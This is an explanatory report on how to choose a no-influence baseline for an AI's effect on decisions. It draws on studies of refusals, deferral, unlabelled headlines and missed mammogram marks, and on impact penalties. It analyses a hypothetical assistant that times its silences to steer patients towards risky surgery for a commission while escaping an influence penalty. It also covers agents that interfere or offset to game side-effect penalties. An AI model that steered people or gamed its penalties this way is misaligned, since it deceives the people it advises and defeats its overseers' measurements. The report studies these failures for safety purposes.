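# Choosing a no-influence baseline for an AI's effect on human decisions

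## Why attributing a decision to an AI needs a comparison

A no-influence baseline is the comparison case in which a developer, researcher or court treats an AI system as having had no effect on a person's decision. People consult AI systems about purchases, medical treatment and legal disputes before they act. To say how much of an act is due to the system, someone has to choose a comparison case and estimate what the person would have done in it.

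The choice of baseline matters most when a developer wants to restrict what a system brings about. Suppose a company forbids its AI agent (a system that uses tools, such as a browser or a payment account, to carry out tasks) to buy computing power. The ban covers only the agent's own purchases, so the agent can still tell an engineer that the team needs more servers, and the engineer can place the order. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on crimes that AI agents might bring people to commit, describes a stronger version that such a ban would also miss, in which an agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform can pay or persuade someone to act.

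Extending the ban to indirect effects requires a way to tell which purchases the agent caused. Counting every purchase completed after a conversation would include one by an engineer who signed the order on Monday and asked the agent a question on Tuesday. Counting only purchases that she would not have made otherwise requires specifying the alternative, and the result can depend on which one is chosen. If the agent had kept quiet, she might have noticed the shortage three weeks later and bought the same servers. If she had asked a colleague, he might have recommended twice as many. If the agent had refused to discuss hardware, she might have taken the refusal as a hint that the budget was in trouble, since refusing is also an action that has effects.

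In this report, a counterfactual is what would have happened if the AI had acted differently or not existed. A policy is a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation. For example, "recommend more servers whenever a job runs slowly" is a policy, and Tuesday's recommendation is one output of it. An incentive is a behaviour that raises the AI's score under its objective, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines incentives similarly, in terms of the reward a system receives in training, and adds that a system may never act on an incentive it has, for instance because its training was too short. Attribution means counting a human decision, or part of the change in it, as an effect of the AI. This is a causal claim and leaves open whether the AI or its developer did anything wrong.

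### The influence formula

Let *a* be the output the AI gave, *b* the baseline (another output, or none at all) and *D* the person's decision. The influence of *a* relative to *b* is the distance between two probability distributions:

$$I(a;b) = d\big(P(D \mid do(a)),\; P(D \mid do(b))\big)$$

The "do" comes from causal modelling. In *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), it marks an intervention that forces a variable to a value, whatever would normally have determined it. So *do(a)* means that somebody sets the AI's output to *a* and leaves everything else about the person alone.

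Making the AI say *a* is different from observing that it said *a*. An assistant may speak favourably of knee surgery mostly to people who have described months of severe pain, and people in severe pain choose surgery more often anyway. The surgery rate among users who got the favourable answer therefore reflects both the answer's effect and the users' pain. Assigning answers at random removes this problem because the answer no longer depends on how much pain a user is in, so researchers use randomised experiments to estimate the two terms in the comparison.

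For a yes/no decision, the natural measure is the difference in percentage points, P(yes | do(*a*)) minus P(yes | do(*b*)). The sign is useful because a positive number means a push towards yes. With more than two options, a common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each option's probability. For two options, this gives the same number without the sign. For three, it can detect changes that a yes/no comparison misses. For example, an answer might leave the share choosing surgery unchanged but move a fifth of people from physiotherapy to doing nothing.

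Nothing in the formula fixes *b*.

### Maya's knee

Maya has a worn knee and asks an assistant whether to have surgery. The numbers below, invented for illustration, are the share of people like her who would choose surgery in each case and the influence of the answer she actually got when that case is the baseline.

| Case | Share choosing surgery | Influence of Maya's answer relative to this case |
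|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built the assistant | 40% | 25 points |
| The assistant stays silent | 45% | 20 points |
| The assistant refuses to answer | 30% | 35 points |
| The assistant gives a balanced answer | 50% | 15 points |
| A typical assistant answers instead | 60% | 5 points |
| Maya gets the answer she in fact got | 65% | (none: this is the answer itself) |

It is easy to invent reasons for the gaps. With no assistant to ask, Maya might have phoned her physiotherapist, who talks some people out of operations. When an assistant is available but doesn't answer, some people may never make that call. A refusal may frighten people because they take it as a sign that the question is dangerous.

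The same answer has an influence of 25, 20, 35, 15 or 5 points, depending on the comparison. Its developer could report that the assistant barely matters, since it adds only 5 points to what people hear elsewhere. A critic could report that it more than doubles the surgery rate, from 30% to 65%. Both calculations would be correct. The refusal also has an influence. In this example, it turns ten people in a hundred away from surgery relative to a world without the assistant, though a cautious developer might see refusing as staying out of Maya's decision.

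Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that anyone who claims an AI influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?" In their formal model of people whose preferences change, they use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline. Whether that baseline or any other deserves special status is a separate dispute.

These percentages don't settle whether the AI caused Maya's own decision. With the first row as the baseline, 40 of a hundred people like her would have had surgery without the assistant, and 65 have it after the answer. Perhaps the answer led 25 people to choose surgery and nobody to decline it. Or perhaps it led all 60 who would have declined to choose surgery, and 35 of the 40 who would have gone ahead to decline. Either way, 65 have surgery. Now suppose Maya had the surgery. The chance that she would not have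 had it without the assistant is 25 in 65, about 38%, in the first case, and 60 in 65, about 92%, in the second. Richens and colleagues describe this quantity, usually called the probability of necessity, and explain that data alone cannot identify it because nobody observes the same person both with and without the answer. With a typical assistant as the baseline, the lower limit falls from 38% to about 8%. So even a perfect experiment with an agreed baseline would measure the influence on people like Maya, but give only a range for the probability that the AI caused *her* decision.

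### Training, measuring and assigning responsibility

People use baselines for three jobs, and a baseline that suits one of them can do damage in another.

In training, the baseline is part of the objective. A developer might penalise the assistant for every point its output moves people away from the baseline, in either direction, which makes the baseline a target. If the target is the typical assistant's 60%, the answer Maya got loses 5 points, the balanced answer loses 10 and a refusal loses 30, so the penalty favours the pushier answer over the balanced one. If the target is the refusal's 30%, refusing carries no penalty and every informative answer carries a large one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a cap instead of a penalty. They compare a person's preferences under the AI's policy with those under a reference policy, then limit both the total gap over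 time and the gap at any single step. They suggest minimal intervention as the reference in some settings and a human tutor in education, but list the choice among the modelling decisions their framework leaves open. That choice matters because training can reinforce any behaviour that exploits a badly chosen reference.

In measurement, nobody optimises against the baseline, and the main requirement is that the researcher can run or observe it. A world in which nobody ever built the assistant is hard to run or observe once millions of people use one. The easiest comparison is often the decider's own earlier choice. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) uses this comparison with AI models in place of people. A model makes a yes/no choice, interacts with another model and chooses again. Influence is the shift in the probability of its choice, and zero means that the interaction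 changed nothing. The method counts shifts towards the other model's answer separately from shifts away from it ("backfiring"), so that the two do not cancel out. Counting them separately would also help with Maya's hundred people. Before-and-after comparison is less reliable with human subjects, who may change their minds between the two choices for reasons unrelated to the AI.

We look back at one decision to assign responsibility for it. Liability law starts from the "but-for" test, which is met if the injury would not have happened without what the defendant did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how lay people make such judgements. In one experiment, similar to the problem of the agent and the engineer, 160 people recruited online in the UK and the US read a story in which an AI gives a person an instruction,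 the person hacks bank accounts, and the victims lose money. Participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100, and also how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

When the AI told the person to make money by hacking, participants rated the human's causal role at about 83 and the AI's at about 57, but their but-for ratings for the two did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment, where the human gave the instruction and the AI did the hacking, participants again rated the human as the larger cause (82 against 62), and the but-for ratings again did not differ significantly. When the AI said only to make money and the person came up with the hacking, the causal ratings moved further apart, to 92 for the human and 25 for the AI, and participants thought the losses about twice as likely without the AI as without the human. People's judgements therefore depend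 partly on the counterfactual, and much of the rest seems to depend on autonomy and intention. Participants were rating short fictional stories, so the results may be a poor guide to how a jury would treat a real case.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, takes a similar approach in its rules for classifying "action distortion", which is roughly when an AI compromises a user's own choice of what to do. The rules exclude actions the user took before the conversation and actions the user chose autonomously with the AI's help. When the evidence is unclear, the default classification is "unknown". The rules don't use the probability of an action under a baseline. If Maya weighed the answer carefully and decided for herself, her surgery would not count as distorted, even though the answer moved people like her by 25 points.

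### Influence, harm and manipulation

The formula measures the amount of influence, not whether it is good or bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that changing people may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran say that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable.

Harm adds a measure of how well things go for the person. Richens and colleagues start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula with an explicit default action, written here as *b*:

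$$h(a,y;b) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_b = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(b,y^*) - U(a,y)\}$$

Here *y* is what happened after action *a*, *y\** is what might have happened under the default, and *U* is the person's utility. The formula counts only the cases in which she would have done better under the default.

Their example shows why the size of a treatment's effect doesn't determine how much harm it does. Half the patients with some disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive. Both raise survival by 30 percentage points compared with no treatment. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is zero.

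The same can happen with advice. Suppose an answer talks ten people with ruined knees out of surgery and ten people with mild knee trouble into it. The surgery rate stays the same, so the measured influence is zero, even though the answer may have harmed twenty people. Conversely, Maya's 25 points may come entirely from people who benefited and can now climb stairs.

Defining harm also requires a baseline, which can differ from the one used to define influence. Richens and colleagues would compare a drug with a placebo, and a negligent doctor with standard clinical practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm as causing an outcome worse than a default. It allows that people may disagree about the default and counts this as a feature of the definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's harm as the utility a person loses relative to a specified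 default decision. These definitions make the choice of default explicit but don't determine which default to use.

Manipulation concerns how a system influences someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe it along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with something like intent, how unaware the person is of the attempt (covertness), and whether it does harm. Covertness is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. Two answers could each bring Maya's group to 65%, one by explaining the trial results accurately and the other by inventing a deadline on the surgeon's waiting list. Both would have the same influence relative to every baseline in the table.

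None of the axes gives a clear test. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations because of people's inertia. Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat this as a possible case of beneficial manipulation, but allow that it could also be called harmful because it bypasses deliberation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes "hidden influence" as the most influential definition of manipulation, but gives the counterexample of a guilt trip, which can manipulate someone who is fully aware of it.

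The European Union has written all three notions into one prohibition. *Article 5* of its AI Act covers techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the conditions that must all be met. Someone must market or use the system, it must use a forbidden technique, the technique must distort behaviour in a way that leads to a changed decision, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion condition is also met if distortion is only the objective, so a manipulative attempt that has no influence can still meet it. According to *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and the European Commission's guidelines on it are non-binding.

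The changed decision has to be one that people "would not have otherwise taken", but the article does not specify what "otherwise" refers to. If Maya's answer had used the fake deadline, it might have changed the decisions of as few as five people in a hundred compared with a typical assistant, but it would have changed the decisions of at least thirty-five compared with a refusal.

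## What "no output" can mean

The most obvious baseline is an AI that produces no output, as in Carroll, Foote and colleagues' model. But at least five situations count as "no output", and the person deciding knows different things in each, so this baseline isn't necessarily equivalent to the AI never having been built.

### Five cases

The table puts Maya in all five. The shares for the unconsulted assistant and the unread answer are new, and invented like the rest.

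| Case | What Maya knows | What she might infer | Share choosing surgery | Influence of the answer she in fact got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never existed | Nothing about it | Nothing | 40% | 25 points |
| It exists, but she doesn't consult it | She could ask | She can always check later | 42% | 23 points |
| She asks and it stays silent | She asked and no reply came | It found nothing to warn her about, or it crashed | 45% | 20 points |
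| She asks and it refuses | It declined her question | The question is a dangerous one | 30% | 35 points |
| It answers, but she doesn't read the answer | An answer is waiting | She has done her homework | 47% | 18 points |

If nobody had built the assistant, the physiotherapist could not have used it to draft Maya's exercise sheet, and Maya's sister could not have asked it about her own hip. If the assistant exists but Maya doesn't use it, it can still affect her through these people.

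She also knows that she can ask it later, which might make her less careful now. The same worry applies to computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If readers know that the software will check after them, they may search less thoroughly. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched each image on their own before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than participants who saw the marks straight away. So knowing that the marks would come later did not seem to make them careless. But both groups had the software, so this comparison can't show how hard people would search if it didn't exist.

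Measuring the "not consulted" case also requires random assignment, because many people who never ask an assistant about surgery have already decided whether to have it.

The unread answer can't affect Maya through its content. Whether the assistant argued for or against surgery, 47% of people like her have it. (Some training proposals rely on this and score an AI on answers that nobody reads.) But the notification on her phone can still affect her, because knowing that an answer is waiting may make her feel that she has looked into the matter. Without the notification, she is in the same position as someone who asked and got no reply, and the share should be 45%.

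The refusal and the unread answer are 17 points apart, more than the 15 points between the balanced answer and the pushier one Maya got. So the choice between two kinds of "no output" can matter more than the choice between two real answers.

### Why silence carries information

Suppose one in ten people with a knee like Maya's also has a heart condition that makes the operation dangerous. The assistant can see their medical records and warns 80% of them. It also warns 5% of the people who are in no such danger. Maya knows all this, asks about surgery and gets no warning. By Bayes' rule, her estimate of the danger should now be

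$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{no warning}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2 + 0.9\times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

She started at 10%. The assistant produced nothing, and her estimate of the risk fell by more than three quarters.

A warning would have raised Maya's estimate to 64%. One person in eight gets a warning, and the average of 64% and 2.3%, weighted by how often people do and don't get one, must be 10%, because the assistant doesn't change who has a bad heart. So if a warning would raise her estimate, the absence of one must lower it, and silence can leave it at 10% only if a warning would too.

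How far her estimate drops depends on whether she thinks the assistant looked at her records. If she thinks there is only an even chance that it did, its silence lowers her estimate to 6.4% instead of 2.3%. If she is sure that it didn't, her estimate stays at 10%. An assistant with no access to her records would be silent about everyone's heart, and if she believed that it had checked, she would go into the operating theatre thinking the risk was 2.3% when it was still 10%.

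A refusal can move the estimate the other way. Suppose the assistant refuses to discuss surgery with 30% of the people in danger and 10% of everyone else, perhaps because heart conditions trigger a cautious rule. Then a refusal raises Maya's estimate from 10% to 25%. This is one possible explanation for the pattern in her table, where people choose surgery more often after silence and less often after a refusal.

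### Missing marks on mammograms

Experiments with computer-aided detection (CAD) software tested this kind of inference long before chatbots. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, together with the software's marks. The researchers chose the cases so that the software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking the wrong place on 11 and nothing on the other nine. Another 19 readers later judged the same films without software output.

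On the nine unmarked cancers, readers with the software correctly recalled the woman for more tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. When the software had marked the wrong place, the figures were 53% and 66%. On healthy films with no marks, readers with the software correctly sent 94% of the women home, compared with 88% for readers without it. We would expect this pattern if readers took an unmarked film as reassurance, since that helps with healthy women and hurts with the cancers the software missed.

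All of the readers with the software had used it in an earlier trial. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had between 7 and 13 films without marks, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 27 films had no marks and nine of them were cancers. Nobody had told the readers that the software would miss so many more. They seem to have applied a sensible rule from the trial, that a film without marks probably shows no cancer, to a set where it worked much less well.

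I would not attribute the whole 25-point gap to a lack of marks. Alberdi and colleagues did not randomise the readers, because they planned the comparison group only after seeing surprising results from the first group. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly (81% against 90%). That difference could be due to chance, or the comparison group may have been more inclined to recall people. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film, but after the researchers reclassified those as normal, the results on unmarked cancers were still 33% with the software and 54% without it.

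Later laboratory studies, summarised in *The message matters*, also found that misses rose above the no-software level when a mark failed to highlight a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may stop searching early when they see no marks, or may find something suspicious and then dismiss it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives some evidence for the second explanation, as participants shown an incorrect mark more often mistook a cancer for a benign lump. The same laboratory has found this in some of its experiments but not all.

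People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists accounted for the software's false-alarm rate when it flagged a mammogram, but ignored it when the software found nothing. Ignoring the false-alarm rate would be a modest mistake in Maya's case. If the assistant gave false warnings to 50% of safe patients instead of 5%, her estimate after silence would be 4.3% instead of 2.3%.

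### Missing labels on headlines

The cleanest evidence comes from news headlines, because the researchers controlled the labels and assigned people at random. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) starts with a Bayesian model much like Maya's, in which a reader estimates how likely it is that fact-checkers have looked at a headline. In the model, putting warnings on some headlines raises belief in the ones without warnings, whatever the reader's starting beliefs.

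In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughly half saw no labels, and the rest saw a "disputed" label on six of the false headlines. The label lowered the average rating of those six from 0.220 to 0.187. The group that saw labels also rated the unlabelled false headlines higher than the other group did (0.229 against 0.220), and the true ones too (0.542 against 0.530). These increases are small, but they are about a third of the size of the label's own effect. Of the participants the researchers asked about the missing labels, 21.5% thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check.

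The second experiment used a much more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. With no labels, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped 12 of the 16 false headlines, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the four unstamped ones. So leaving a false headline unstamped while stamping others raised hypothetical sharing of it by about 6 percentage points, compared with using no labels at all.

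This inference was reasonable, since 16 of the 20 headlines without a stamp were true, compared with 16 of the 32 overall. But it misled people about the four unstamped headlines that were false.

A third group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones, which left four of each unstamped. Because headlines that had been checked and found true now had their own stamp, people could no longer infer anything from a missing stamp. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

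### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Many developers want AI systems to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to a person. This is usually called selective prediction, or deferral. Researchers often evaluate it by simulation, using old records of how people decided alone and assuming that people will decide the same way when the AI defers. In the terms of Maya's table, this treats an announced refusal as equivalent to a world without the assistant.

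Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras. They showed 198 people 80 pictures that an AI system had been too uncertain to classify, and asked whether each contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note.

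The note contains no information about whether there is an animal in the picture. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the picture was hard and concentrated more, but they didn't measure effort. Even in the condition with no message, participants had already learned about the system and practised with it, so this was not a world without AI. In Maya's table, that condition is closest to the assistant that stays silent.

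*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which 259 clinicians in nine US states treated patients described in written case notes. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients with no AI and then six with one. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed a score for every condition, even when the score was wrong. For the other 134, the researchers replaced the wrong scores and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

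The results below are for the conditions where the AI's score was wrong or hidden.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones, which stayed 11 points above the level without AI, about as high as when clinicians saw a wrong score. A simulation that assumed clinicians behave as they do alone would have predicted 31%.

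Clinicians in the deferral group had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue. The researchers had therefore told them plainly not to infer anything from the message. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took deferral to mean the absence of a diagnosis anyway, or that the scores still on the screen made the other conditions easier to think of. I find the explanation about visible scores plausible, because Bondi's participants judged one thing at a time and deferral helped them.

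The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change. The intervals are wide (22 to 42% for missed treatments without AI, and 31 to 53% with deferral), and the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. The study also used written cases in an online survey, so a missed treatment harmed nobody.

### After a refusal

Chatbot refusals differ from deferrals because they often suggest something about the person's request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses that decline a request to maintain safety and ethical standards, and lists styles ranging from a brief denial to open criticism of the question. "The assistant refused" can therefore describe many different outputs. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that people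 find a brief denial more frustrating than one that redirects them. Maya's 30% would presumably change if the refusal included the phone number of an orthopaedic nurse.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares users' ratings of refusals with their ratings of full answers. On all seven measures it reports, ratings of explained refusals were closer to those of full answers than ratings of direct refusals were, but they were still not close.

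Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs to estimate how a refusal affects what people do next. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users do in the two cases comes close to an experiment. Kireyev looked at whether the user wrote another message after the first reply. In seven of the 13 samples with enough data, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

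People who send risky prompts tend to leave early even without a refusal, so a naive comparison would have greatly overstated the effect of refusals. For one model, Koala-13b, users who got a refusal were 21 points less likely to write again than users who didn't. After Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the gap was 3 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

By contrast, many GPT-3.5-turbo users in one sample persisted after a refusal, and 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the request. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes people using chatbots for mental health support, including some who came to accept a refusal, some who gave up on the system, and one who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Someone in Maya's position could also switch, in which case the effect of refusing her would depend on what the next chatbot tells her.

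It is unclear whether people infer anything about an AI's answers from its refusals to answer other questions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated replies from an AI system over 18 exchanges. Some versions never refused, and others refused rarely or often. If a system declines when it is unsure, its remaining answers should be more reliable, but participants rated the answers of refusing systems no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. They may have been right, because the refusing systems in the experiment still gave false answers as well as true ones.

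Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A developer who trains on user satisfaction would therefore push the system towards answering, even when its answers are likely to be false.

These studies of refusals measured ratings, further messages and people's own accounts, but not decisions like Maya's. The size of the gap between silence and refusal in her table, 15 points, is therefore still a guess. The experiments on mammograms, headlines and clinicians did measure decisions, and found effects of about 1 to 25 points.

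### Steering by choosing when to be silent

Suppose a developer trains an assistant with a penalty for influence, using silence as the baseline. The target is then for 45% of people to choose surgery, the same share as after silence.

Using silence as the baseline penalises useful answers. Suppose a warning cuts the share of patients with the dangerous heart condition who go ahead with surgery from 45% to 15%. The assistant would receive a 30-point penalty for giving the warning and none for staying silent. An assistant trained on the penalty alone would learn to stop warning people, and one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and the penalty would warn less often than it should.

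Worse, an assistant with some other goal can use silence to pursue it. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are in danger. The assistant's developer earns a commission on operations at the Northern clinic. At the Southern clinic, the assistant warns 80 of the patients in danger and 5% of the others. At the Northern clinic, it warns no one. Patients at both clinics know its reputation for catching heart problems and assume it follows the same rule at both.

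Of the 80 Northern patients who should have had a warning, 45% go ahead instead of 15%, which makes 24 extra dangerous operations. Those operations incur no influence penalty. The whole penalty comes from the Southern clinic, where the assistant behaved well, and its warnings there make its silence reassuring in the North.

The steering range gets wider if the developer scores every reply without medical content as zero, including refusals. Then the assistant can put Maya's group at 45% by staying silent, at 30% by refusing, or anywhere in between by mixing the two.

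Using a world without the assistant as the baseline fixes some of this. It would count the false reassurance, since 40% of people would have chosen surgery without the assistant and 45% do so when it says nothing. But that effect is only 5 points, while the missing warning made a difference of 30. Whether the other 25 points should be attributed to the assistant depends on whether failing to warn someone can cause what she does next, a disputed question about omissions. Scoring the assistant's whole policy, instead of one reply at a time, would at least show the difference between the two clinics.

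No system in the experiments above learned to time its silences. The mammogram software failed by accident, and researchers decided which headlines to label and which predictions to hide. But the experiments do show that people respond to missing output in ways that a system could exploit. A company that wants people to keep chatting also has a reason to make its system refuse less. Kireyev warns that companies could use the method for measuring the cost of refusals to do this, and that their systems could then refuse fewer harmful requests.

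### The case for the baseline

Still, treating silence as zero influence has several advantages. It is simple, because nobody has to write a reference answer or argue about whether that answer is balanced. It is also easy to check, because logs record whether the system produced anything, and a company can withhold replies from a random 1% of users and compare their decisions with those of other users. Finally, developers don't need a view about what people ought to decide. A developer who has no idea whether Maya should have surgery can still record that the answer moved people like her by 20 points.

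The effect of silence is also sometimes small enough to ignore. In Pennycook's first experiment, a missing label changed accuracy ratings by about one point in a hundred. If an answer moves people by 25 points, a one-point error in the baseline makes little difference. Where silence has an effect of 11 points, as with Jabbour's clinicians, the error is too large to ignore.

The no-output baseline is less simple than its defence suggests, because "no output" can mean several things. Blank replies, refusals and deferral messages are easy to check, but people draw conclusions from them. A world without the system is much closer to what "no influence" is supposed to mean. Jabbour and colleagues could create that condition by leaving a specialist tool out of the first three cases, but this is not an option for a popular assistant.

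The claim that silence needs no view about what people should decide seems to me half right. The developer doesn't need an opinion on whether a patient should have knee surgery, but someone still has to choose whether the screen stays blank or shows a refusal, and what the refusal says. Those choices influence people's decisions, and scoring that influence as zero means nobody has to justify the choices.

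One fix is to design the system so that silence carries no information. Pennycook and colleagues did this with the "TRUE" stamps, and an assistant could do something similar by telling Maya "I haven't checked your heart records" instead of saying nothing about her heart. But that statement is itself an output, and it won't always work, since clinicians who had ticked a box about what deferral meant still missed more treatments.

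People may also interpret silence differently as they get used to a system. In Jabbour's data, missed treatments rose by 13 points under deferral among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test that difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause. If it is, a baseline measured at a product's launch would be out of date within a year or two.

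## Comparing against inaction over time

Every comparison so far has concerned a single reply. But Maya may talk to her assistant for weeks before she decides about her knee, so a baseline in which the assistant does nothing could start at different times. The assistant could have done nothing since the day she installed it, or advised her all week and gone quiet this morning. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, faced the same choice when they tried to train simulated robots that don't break things.

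### Impact penalties

An agent that earns its reward for carrying a box across a room will walk straight into a vase, because the vase has no place in the reward. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. An impact penalty is a way to do without the list. It is a term in the agent's objective that charges the agent for changing the world relative to a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

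$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state is from *s′*, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable *β*, the agent goes around the vase, which takes slightly longer, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The influence formula for Maya has the same form as *d*, but compares two distributions over her decision instead of two states of a room.

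Researchers have mainly used three baselines.

| Baseline | The comparison case | For Maya on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Maya as she was on Monday morning |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since it began | Maya on Thursday if the assistant had never replied to her |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Maya on Thursday after everything the assistant told her up to Wednesday, if it had kept quiet today |

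Models usually include "doing nothing" as an explicit option, called a no-op. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a stronger inaction baseline, in which nobody ever deploys the agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that the two can differ, because an agent's mere presence can change things. For Maya, the two baselines differ by 5 points.

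### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid-shaped simulations. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for departing from that state has a reason to take the sushi away. Interference means staying near the baseline by blocking changes that the agent did not cause.

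The researchers scored behaviour from 0 (takes the sushi) to 1 (leaves it alone). With the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0 under two of the three distance measures: relative reachability, which counts the states the agent can no longer get to, and attainable utility, which tracks how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The third measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so it had no effect. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1, because the customer also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing.

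*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the term against side effects. If some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy of doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The paper's method rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi every time, because tasks involving sushi would otherwise become impossible. It stopped taking the sushi when the reward counted only tasks that would still have been possible after doing nothing.

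Initial inaction has a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action to return to the baseline. In the second simulation of 2018, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the 50 points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

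The stepwise baseline passed both tests. It penalizes the agent once, when the agent lifts the vase. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would count as a new change.

### Delayed effects

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. A simple stepwise penalty misses this, because nothing is broken while the vase is falling, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last second. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what follows if the agent does nothing more. The designer runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state in which the agent did nothing instead, and compares the two. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go.

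Victoria Krakovna, the first author of both papers, described what rollouts still miss in a post on the forum LessWrong, where her user name is Vika. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives two examples. In the first, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. An open door can let in strangers or a wind that knocks over a vase. The rollout predicts these effects, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the open door is the default, so leaving it open adds no penalty.

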